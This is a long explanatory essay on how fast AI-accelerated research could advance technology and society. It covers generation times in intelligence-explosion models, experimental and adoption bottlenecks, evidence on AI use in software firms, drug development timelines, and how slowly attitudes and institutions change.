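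Copies of an AI system also tend to share the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make a group of AI systems more varied than a human team. Each system could also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress without adding more systems.

Trammell shows that there is a ceiling at any given moment on how much extra research effort can speed up progress, but nobody knows how high it is. To find the point at which extra agents add little, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling rises.

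### The time between generations

An improvement in AI has to be built into a working system before it can help with further research. The time this takes is called the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that generation time largely determines what kind of intelligence explosion is possible.

The equations behind most forecasts of an intelligence explosion treat feedback as continuous, so every small improvement helps immediately. If growth keeps speeding up in the usual version of these equations, AI quality becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord instead counts separate generations. Each one adds a finite amount, so quality can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations finish before then. Two conditions have to hold:

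1. The generation times, added together, have a finite total.
2. The gains, added together, have no limit.

Quality can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If successive generations take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on, halving each time, all of them together take 12 months. If they take 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, with the nth taking 6/n months, the total grows without limit and quality does not become infinite at any finite date.

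The following table compares two hypothetical AI systems that both start with a quality of 2. System A's quality squares every generation, but a generation always takes six months. System B's quality rises by only 1 every generation, but each generation takes half as long as the last.

| Generations completed | Months passed, System A | Quality, System A | Months passed, System B | Quality, System B |
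|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 256 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 24 | 65,536 | 11.25 | 6 |
| Infinitely many | never | – | 12 | unlimited |

System A's quality grows faster than any exponential but is always finite. System B gains very little with each improvement, yet in principle its quality becomes infinite after a year. Yudkowsky's researchers who run on the chips they improve resemble System B, because each doubling in chip speed halves the time they need for the next doubling.

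Ord thinks it is very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some kinds of feedback are slow. A successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades to design, and a better method of training a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes it good at research, so he expects the gains from rewriting them to run out quickly.

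If there is a shortest possible generation time, he thinks the most plausible outcome is a period of acceleration followed by steady growth at a much higher rate. Suppose each generation improves AI by 50%, and the generation time falls from a year to a month and stays there. Growth then rises from 50% a year to about 130-fold a year. Eventually progress slows as it approaches other limits, such as hardware or training data.

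Ord's argument is much stronger against forecasts of infinite growth than against forecasts of very fast growth. He notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would compress ten years of progress into one and bring many of the same dangers. The argument also weakens the evidence from measured returns, because returns above 1 for a few years don't show whether the generation time will keep falling. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

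In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how a fixed delay between generations, τ (tau), limits acceleration when the pace of research is extremely high. He defines R as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one generation to the next, but its growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect takes at least six months to double, no matter how many researchers are added.

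### Ways around the slow steps

Better thinking can't shorten a five-day experiment, but it may reduce the number of experiments a project needs. In the 100-day project, the 20 days of laboratory work might be four experiments of five days each. A researcher who chose them better might need only two. The project would then take 10.8 days instead of 20.8, making it more than nine times faster than the original 100 days. This exceeds the fivefold maximum given by Amdahl's law because that limit assumes the project still needs 20 days of laboratory work.

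This is the most convincing reply, because it applies to every field in which researchers have some choice of method. They can also choose projects that need fewer slow steps. The reply is weaker when a long experiment, such as a ten-year medical trial, is unavoidable.

AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that if an experiment with a thousandth of the usual computing power accurately predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A fixed gain like this doesn't change their conditions for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at predicting large results from small ones could keep increasing the number of useful experiments without buying more computers. However, a small test can easily underestimate an improvement whose advantage grows with scale, as happened with transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

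More efficient training could shorten each generation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Halving the time would take about 69 reductions of that size. The savings also shorten a generation only if developers use them to finish training sooner. If they instead train a larger model in the same number of months, each generation brings a bigger gain but takes just as long.

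Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, and training is only part of a generation. If a generation takes three months of training and three months of research, testing and preparation, instant training would only halve its length. Automation may shorten the other steps too, but each could have its own minimum.

Developers can avoid some of the delay by giving an existing model a little extra training or better tools instead of retraining it from scratch. Such changes can improve research much sooner than a new model can. Their main weakness is that the gains may run out unless developers eventually train a better model.

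These replies matter most for claims about the first months after automation. Forethought argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with the same computers. If every generation required a new model that took three months to train and test, only two generations would fit in six months, and each would have to bring a very large gain. Dozens could fit if most of the gains came from changes that took days.

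### Delays that people choose

Some research steps are slow because people have decided that they should be. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethical approval for research on people and animals, safety approval for work on dangerous microbes, and legal agreements for sharing data, all of which can take many months. It also lists the years it takes to train a scientist, slow hiring, and visa delays. AIs doing research would avoid most training and hiring delays, since nobody has to recruit each copy separately, but they would still need approval to test a drug on people.

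People can add delays to AI research for safety. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains, and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. More computers or better researchers wouldn't shorten these delays, but a company or government could end them immediately, so forecasting them partly requires forecasting politics.

How often a delay recurs matters more than how long it lasts. A single two-month pause sets later progress back by about two months if nothing else changes, but a two-month safety review of every new generation slows every generation. If each generation improves AI by 50% and would otherwise take a month, the review extends that to three months, and growth falls from about 130-fold a year to about fivefold.

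A review of this kind slows an explosion but may not prevent one. In Burtsev's model, the length of the delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, so improvements would still build on one another, only more slowly. A rule meant to stop this would have to weaken the feedback, for example by restricting how much AI systems contribute to designing their successors.

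## From faster research to technology in use

Faster research produces inventions sooner, but an invention changes little until someone turns it into a working product and people start using it. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. According to Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress essay *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), steam engines took more than fifty years to become widely used in factories and about a hundred in ships and trains. He adds that farmers still ploughed with horses two centuries after Newcomen.

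A forecaster can measure progress at any of four stages, and a historical rate may hold at one of them and break at another.

| Stage | What happens | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Someone finds a new method | Test scores, papers, patents |
| Working product | Someone makes it reliable and cheap enough to use | Software releases, approved drugs |
| Adoption | People and firms start using it | Share of firms using it, hours of use |
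| Effect | It changes output or welfare | Productivity, life expectancy |

If AI helped chemists find promising drugs ten times as fast but hospitals changed their practice at the usual speed, life expectancy might follow its old trend for years, even though the past rate of drug discovery would no longer be useful for forecasting future discoveries.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress, at the recent average pace, within ten years. The ten years start soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers, when AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. They think parity is likely within two decades. Their argument has five steps:

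1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Even in a cautious scenario, it would grow fivefold a year after parity.
3. More research effort produces faster progress, after discounts for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find.
4. Fivefold growth for ten years multiplies effort by about ten million, while a century of progress requires a factor of only about a thousand.
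5. Physical work and slow experiments raise the requirement, but not enough to use up that margin.

The 25-fold figure in the second step combines two trends. The computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year. Effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows about tenfold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that this makes a system of fixed ability ten times cheaper to run. The cost of running a model of a given standard fell about 500-fold in under three years, which supports their assumption.

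But one of their footnotes describes a less favourable relationship, in which training efficiency has to quadruple for running costs to halve. The AI workforce would then grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. In the cautious scenario, effort would grow about threefold a year and end the decade 100,000 times higher instead of ten million times. That is still well above a thousand, but it leaves much less room for the deductions in the fifth step.

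### Why ten times the pace takes a thousand times the effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the standard growth equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy. With these values, 4% annual growth in effort produces 1.25% annual growth in technology. Making progress ten times as fast takes far more than ten times the effort.

Researchers duplicate one another's work, so the pace of progress rises less than in proportion to effort. With λ at 0.75, an immediate tenfold increase in pace takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find. Over an ordinary century, effort would have to grow by 4% a year, or about 50-fold in total, just to keep the pace steady. Fitting that century of progress into a decade requires the same 50-fold increase on top of the first, so effort has to end the decade about 21.5 × 50, or roughly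 1,100, times higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate at least 600 times and use 1,000 in their summary.

Solving the equation for different paths of effort gives the following results.

| Research effort over ten years | Progress, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Grows by 4% a year, as before | 10 |
| Jumps to ten times its old level and stays there | 33 |
| Doubles every year | 81 |
| Grows fivefold every year | 280 |

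In the second row, progress is 5.6 times as fast at first but only about twice as fast by the end of the decade, because the remaining improvements are harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse give somewhat higher figures for the last two rows, about 100 and more than 300 years, but the difference has little effect on their argument.

### Physical work and experiments that have to wait

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a weight of 70%, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical inputs 30%. If physical inputs didn't grow, an immediate tenfold increase in pace would take about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. For the whole decade, they raise the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their formula gives about 19,000-fold, which is still far below ten million but not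 so far below 100,000.

The formula also assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, with the same weights, unlimited thinking could at first make research at most about 2.5 times as fast. A century of progress in a decade would then be impossible unless people or robots also built many more laboratories.

Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, which also limits how much extra effort can speed up research. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell and try an equation in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. But this equation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" when that is included.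 Including it with β at 2.4, and letting effort grow fivefold a year, gives only about 35 years of progress in the decade. Whether a century of progress fits into a decade therefore depends more on how much research has to happen in sequence than on the number of AI researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems doing research could choose experiments better and replace some of them with simulations. With AI doing the thinking, people could run more experiments in parallel, and robots could later take over that work. For example, they estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, produced in one year. Researchers still need experiments, however, to learn many of the properties that matter for drugs.

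They also point out that overall progress is an average. Medicine and particle physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough to make up a century of progress. This is true of invention, but it doesn't fit well with their equation, which they calibrate on total factor productivity. An invention raises measured productivity only when firms use it, so a hundred years' worth of new theorems might barely affect it. The equation treats inventing and using as a single step, which could mislead when research suddenly accelerates, though it did little harm while both moved at a steady pace. Their argument is much stronger as a forecast of inventions than as a forecast of the technology people will have in their homes and hospitals.

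### Rebuilding the factory

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider major technologies.

Electricity is their main historical example. Citing the economic historian Paul David, they report that electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. In older factories, one large engine turned a long shaft, with the machines lined up along it. Replacing that engine with one large electric motor brought little gain. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines in the order that materials moved through the building. Owners also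 had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, which they learned by trial and error across many industries.

Steam is weaker evidence of slow adoption, because most of the delays that Crawford lists came from unfinished inventions. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill. It burned so much fuel that it paid only where energy was cheap, and it was too heavy to put on wheels. Tractors were too heavy for farmers' soil until they had internal combustion engines. Faster research could have shortened all of these delays, but it would have done less for the factory owners who had to rebuild around electric motors.

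Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods, largely because complex models are harder to test in every situation that might arise. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which suggests the doctor already suspected an infection.

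Developers also can't rely on rapid trial and error when a product's errors can hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but the process took more than two decades because each round of practice had to be safe enough for public roads.

### Whether AI can speed its own adoption

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there may be fixed lags of a few years, but say these would delay a century of technological progress in a decade, not prevent it. They expect the rewards for adopting AI to be very large. In one example, a robot costs $100,000, works around the clock and replaces labour worth $250,000 a year, so it pays for itself in less than six months. Early robots would probably be human-shaped, because most equipment is built for people, so a firm could use them without first redesigning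 its factory. Any country that waived slow building permits could also outgrow those that kept them.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer a similar argument by saying that many limits lie outside AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Much of the knowledge in a firm is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

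Adopting a technology takes some intellectual work that AI could do. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit AI into their operations, and future AI systems might do much of that job. They could also redesign a factory floor or retrain its staff. AI should therefore spread fastest where one owner can decide alone and mistakes do little harm. It can do less to speed up adoption where a legislature must first change a rule.

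The reply about fixed lags also works only if the delay stays the same length when research speeds up. Suppose every new treatment takes ten years to reach patients, and research becomes ten times as fast. Patients see no change for ten years, and then treatments improve ten times as fast. But suppose instead that hospitals can absorb only five new treatments a year, and laboratories go from producing five a year to fifty. Patients still get five a year, and the backlog grows by 45 every year. Those five may be better than before, since hospitals can pick the best of fifty, but waiting longer doesn't bring the tenfold pace. Historical adoption times don't show which kind of delay to expect, because research never sped up enough to create such a backlog.

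### Software, where adoption is fastest

Recent evidence from programmers covers several of the stages. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a one-year goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a package of code changes that someone checks before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

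Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. By comparing each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues estimated that AI had increased output 1.46-fold by the end of the period. Two stricter methods gave average effects of adopting AI of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI.

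The company reached its target in ten months, far faster than factories adapted to electricity. Conditions there were unusually favourable, with no limits on staff use of commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. As with the old factories, the gains were uneven. Developers' output rose by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Newer collections also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

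The company mostly avoided a bottleneck in checking the extra code by handing the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise. The study measures changes to code rather than their value, so it can't show whether customers got anything more useful.

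In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closer to measuring finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

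| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, so it doesn't contradict the results from the company that He and colleagues studied.

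Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which implies a severe bottleneck. The estimate comes from a period when people still did most of the later steps. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of one such step within months, so the bottleneck may not stay where it is.

METR's caution about judging progress by the amount of AI-written code also applies outside AI companies. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which uses data on 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

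### How many firms use AI

Outside software, the best regular figures on AI use come from a US Census Bureau survey of a representative sample of firms. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed (2026), reporting on a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter.

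Estimates of AI adoption depend on whom the survey counts. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. In a separate survey of individuals, about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025 (summarised in Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

Past growth is hard to measure from the series because the Census Bureau changed its question that same month. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. Around 9% of firms said yes to the old question in mid-2025. If the two series are joined, adoption appears to double in about six months, but some of the added firms may already have been using AI in ways the old question didn't cover. Adoption was growing quickly before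 the change, by 68% in the year to September 2025 according to Allen's calculation.

The survey can't test the claim that transforming the economy will take decades, because it counts a bakery that drafts its adverts with a chatbot the same as a manufacturer that has rebuilt its production around AI. Factory owners also bought electric motors long before they rearranged their buildings. Hours of use are more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now old, and a current count of hours would be more useful for forecasting than another count of firms.

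### From an idea for a drug to the patient

Both sides of this dispute expect drug development to be hard to speed up. The following table uses a hypothetical drug to show why. All the times are round numbers assumed to show how the stages combine, and none comes from a study.

| Stage | Assumed years now | Assumed years with AI | Why AI helps, or doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing the drug | 4 | 0.5 | Mostly thinking and simulation |
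| Laboratory and animal tests | 1.5 | 1 | Better planning, but animals still need time to respond |
| Trials in people | 6.5 | 5 | Faster recruitment and analysis, but the same follow-up |
| Review by regulators | 1 | 0.5 | Faster reading, but people still decide |
| Spread to half of the patients who could benefit | 7 | 5 | Easier training, but doctors and insurers still have to agree |
| Total | 20 | 12 | |

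Making design eight times as fast makes the whole path only about 1.7 times as fast. Making design instant would save only another six months. Most of the remaining time is spent observing patients and persuading doctors.

Shortening the trials would help more. Suppose a blood test after a few months could reliably predict whether a drug lets patients live longer. Researchers would no longer have to follow patients for years. If this cut the trials from five years to two, the total would fall to nine years. But researchers would first need some long trials to check that the blood test was reliable, and regulators would have to accept the test.

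Regulators can also move faster, within limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a key American meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice. Saving a month matters a great deal in a pandemic but barely shortens a twelve-year path.

AI could also increase the number of drugs approved each year without shortening the time each one takes. If one in ten drugs entering human trials now succeeds and AI raises this to three in ten by choosing better candidates, the same number of trials would produce three times as many approved drugs. That would be a large gain for patients, but they would have to wait for it. In the first years after parity, nearly all newly approved drugs would be ones people had designed before AI took over. On the assumed times, a drug AI began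 designing on the first day would be approved in year seven and reach half its patients in year twelve, two years after the decade ended.

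## How quickly attitudes and institutions change

Much of the wait for a new drug comes from getting regulators, doctors and insurers to agree to its use. Changing a society's laws and customs takes agreement among far more people, and faster research may not speed up that agreement.

Social change is any lasting shift in how people live together, what they believe about one another, or the rules they live under. It counts as social progress only if it is an improvement by a stated measure or moral standard, so a society can change quickly without making progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes universal human rights and feminism among the last century's political developments, but also fascism and Maoism. A forecaster who measured only how fast new political ideas spread would count all four as evidence of rapid social change.

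Every common measure of social change has weaknesses.

| Measure | What it captures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laws passed | Formal rights and duties | Governments may not enforce them, and a count gives a small amendment the same weight as a bill of rights |
| Survey attitudes | What people say they believe | Answers depend on the wording, and people may hide unpopular views |
| Democracy indices | How freely people vote, speak and organise | Many rely partly on experts' judgement, and one score hides which freedoms changed |
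| Homicide rate | Killings | Better emergency medicine lowers it without making anyone less violent |

Rosenfeld (2017) notes in *Moving a Mountain* that an American election survey asked about "the women's liberation movement" until 1984 and "the women's movement" from 1986, so some of the apparent change in opinion may come from the new wording. Comparing only the first and last years of a survey also hides reversals. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% during 1963, but had fallen below 20% by 1965.

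### Replacing generations and changing minds

Public opinion can change through what sociologists call cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood, or because individuals change their minds. Argument and personal contact can speed up changes of mind but not cohort replacement, so cohort replacement fits the calendar reading well, while changes of mind fit the effort reading better.

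Generational replacement changes public opinion slowly, as a rough calculation shows. If people spend about 60 years as adults, about one adult in 60 is new each year. Suppose that 80% of new adults support a reform, compared with 30% of the people who die. Support then rises by 50/60, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. Even if every new adult supported the reform and everyone who died had opposed it, support would rise by only about 1.7 points a year.

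American support for same-sex marriage grew slightly faster than this extreme case allows. Rosenfeld reports that it rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, and estimates the pace at 1.76 percentage points a year. He also measured 482 other attitudes in the General Social Survey, which has questioned American adults since 1972. The median attitude changed by 0.24 points a year.

Support for same-sex marriage has risen within generations, so many people must have changed their minds. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, support had risen since 2004 from 20% to 49% among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 45% to 78% among those born after 1980. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, likewise conclude from earlier studies that changes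 within generations mattered much more than the replacement of older generations by younger ones.

Most attitudes seem to be far more stable. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions that the survey put to the same people three times, at two-year intervals. They compared two models of how a person answers:

- Active updating: this year's answer = the last answer + new influences
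- Settled dispositions: this year's answer = a fixed tendency + temporary influences

People who update their views keep giving the new answer, whereas people with settled dispositions tend to drift back to the old one. If everyone's dispositions were settled, only about half of those who gave a new answer in the second interview would repeat it in the third. For example, 2,259 people were asked in three interviews whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first two. If their dispositions were settled, about 129 of them would have kept the new answer in the third interview. In fact 147 did, a difference of 18 people, or less than 1% of the sample.

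About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change in individuals. On most questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change in their views over two years, and the share did not exceed 5% on any question. Some views, including whether most people can be trusted, showed lasting change only among people aged 30 or under. Gay rights were the clearest exception, as all six questions about them showed lasting change.

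These results support the calendar reading for many attitudes. But Kiley and Vaisey say replacement was the main reason support for legal marijuana grew, which probably overstates its role. On one of Rosenfeld's measures, that support has grown as fast since 1988 as support for same-sex marriage. Near the middle of the scale, that is about 1.7 points a year, which replacement could produce only in the extreme case above. Kiley and Vaisey's test compares people with one another, so it could miss a shift that moved nearly everyone by a similar amount.

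Interviews over four years could also miss slower changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running surveys and describes growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life events. Danigelis (2007) used surveys from 1972 to 2004 and reports significant shifts in attitudes within generations over the age of 60.

### What made opinion move

The share of American adults who called sex between two people of the same sex "always wrong" rose to 77% in 1991, then fell by 11 points in two years. Attitudes changed direction at the same time in three generations, with average ages of about 20, 40 and 60. Rosenfeld suggests that the causes were Bill Clinton's public support for gay people in his 1992 presidential campaign and the growing number of gay people who came out to friends and relatives.

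The evidence for Clinton's influence is mostly the timing, but there is more evidence about personal contact. The share of Americans who said they had a gay friend or acquaintance rose from 23% in 1985 to 67% by 2008. After allowing for age, party, region and other differences, Rosenfeld estimates that having a gay friend would raise a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage from 35% to 53%. But Lee and Mutz (2018) point out that gay people may come out mainly to those they expect to be accepting, so surveys taken at a single time can't show that contact changed anyone's mind.

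If contact with gay people did increase support for same-sex marriage, it worked slowly. Most Americans had a gay friend by around 1995, but most didn't support same-sex marriage until around 2012.

Money is a poor measure of the effort behind this change. In the early 1990s, the main national groups that opposed gay rights raised more than ten times as much as the main groups that supported them. In 2010 they still raised about three times as much, even though public opinion was moving against them. Social reform also differs from technology because almost every campaign for a reform meets a campaign against it, whereas laboratories rarely try to make a technology such as solar panels more expensive. More effort can therefore speed up, stop or reverse a social change, depending on which side makes it.

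More recent figures show how risky it is to extend a social trend. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 (Newsday) to 71% in 2022, or about 1.7 points a year. Extending that line gives about 78% in 2026, but Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) put the actual figure at 65%. Among Republicans, support fell from 55% in 2022 (Gallup) to 37% in 2026 (GO Magazine). Generations don't replace one another that fast, so people must have changed their minds or changed parties.

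### Scientific fields after a leader dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, part of research would move only as fast as one generation replaces another, however many AI systems took part in it.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim. It compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61, with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the star's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The outsiders' extra papers were unusually influential. The number of their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%,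 while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders mostly seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. In some fields, however, a star's collaborators could limit newcomers' access to funding or publication after the star died.

This supports a weak version of Planck's claim. The total number of papers rose by only about 5%, which could easily be due to chance, so the deaths changed who led each field and what they worked on more than how many papers the field produced. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

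Even a slight reluctance to challenge eminent scientists could matter more if research sped up. If research moved ten times as fast, a scientist who dominated a field for 25 years would dominate it for 250 years' worth of research at today's pace. AI systems doing research might be less reluctant, but the people who decide what those systems work on might not be.

### Fixed intervals and sudden reforms

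Institutions' procedures help determine when they act. Elections come every few years, courts wait for cases to reach them, and many treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. These delays can affect what a society decides as well as when.

In 2003, the highest court in Massachusetts ordered the state to legalise same-sex marriage. Opponents tried to overturn the decision by amending the state's constitution, which required votes in more than one session of the legislature. They began with the support of the governor, the Catholic Church and well-funded national groups. The amendment failed at the last vote, in 2007. By then, public support for same-sex marriage had grown, nearly every legislator represented married same-sex couples, and a new governor supported their right to marry. A faster procedure might have let the amendment pass, but if opinion had been moving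 the other way, the same delay would have helped the opponents of same-sex marriage.

Some changes depend on single events that no one could predict from a trend. In 1987, the Senate rejected Robert Bork, a firm opponent of gay rights, for a seat on the Supreme Court. Anthony Kennedy took the seat instead, and in 2015 he cast a deciding vote in the 5–4 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide.

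In wars and crises, when enough people agree that waiting is dangerous, institutions can often act much faster than usual. The US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 on the day it received the bill. Governments founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than seven years around the end of the Second World War.

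Fast reform can also do great harm. President Roosevelt signed the order that led to the internment of Japanese Americans only about ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Cultural lag

In his 1922 book *Social Change*, the sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the changes in law and custom it calls for. One of his examples was factory machinery, which injured many American workers for decades before most states passed laws to compensate them.

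When laws lag behind technology by a fixed number of years, the lag does more damage if technology moves faster. Suppose the lag is 30 years. If technology starts to advance ten times as fast and the lag stays the same, laws will eventually be behind by the equivalent of 300 years of progress at the old pace. To keep the gap as it was, legislators would have to cut the lag to three years.

Ogburn's idea fits workplace injuries better than same-sex marriage, where no new machine obviously made the old law obsolete. It also assumes that people can tell what the right adjustment is, but they may disagree about it.

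The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. According to the National Law Review, a second law that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

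The first postponement lasts 16 months. In that time, AI time horizons would grow about fivefold if they doubled every seven months, and more than 40-fold if they doubled every 89 days, the pace METR measured for recent systems. When the rules first apply, AI systems may therefore be far more capable than those in use on the original date.

But the EU chose to delay, and did so quickly. Postponing part of the law took only about eight months, while passing it had taken more than three years. The Commission argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. A longer lag is not necessarily worse government, because the postponement could improve the rules if the extra time produces clearer standards.

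### A century of inventions in ten years

To show what happens when technology advances faster than decision-making, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. People land on the moon in 1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in 1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader.

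If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version, in which technology advances as it did from 1925 to 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People have about a tenth as much time to think about each invention. They would probably make worse decisions, although MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

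The second version is more convincing, because faster research would leave less time between one dangerous weapon and the next, so governments would have less time to learn from each crisis before the next. Faster research would not by itself have shortened the Cuban missile crisis from 13 days to 31 hours, because its length depended on ships, messages and negotiations.

Generational turnover would also continue at its old pace. If roughly one in 60 adults is new each year, a decade replaces only about a sixth of the adult population. If a century's worth of new technology arrived in that decade, most of the adults judging it would have formed their attitudes before it began.

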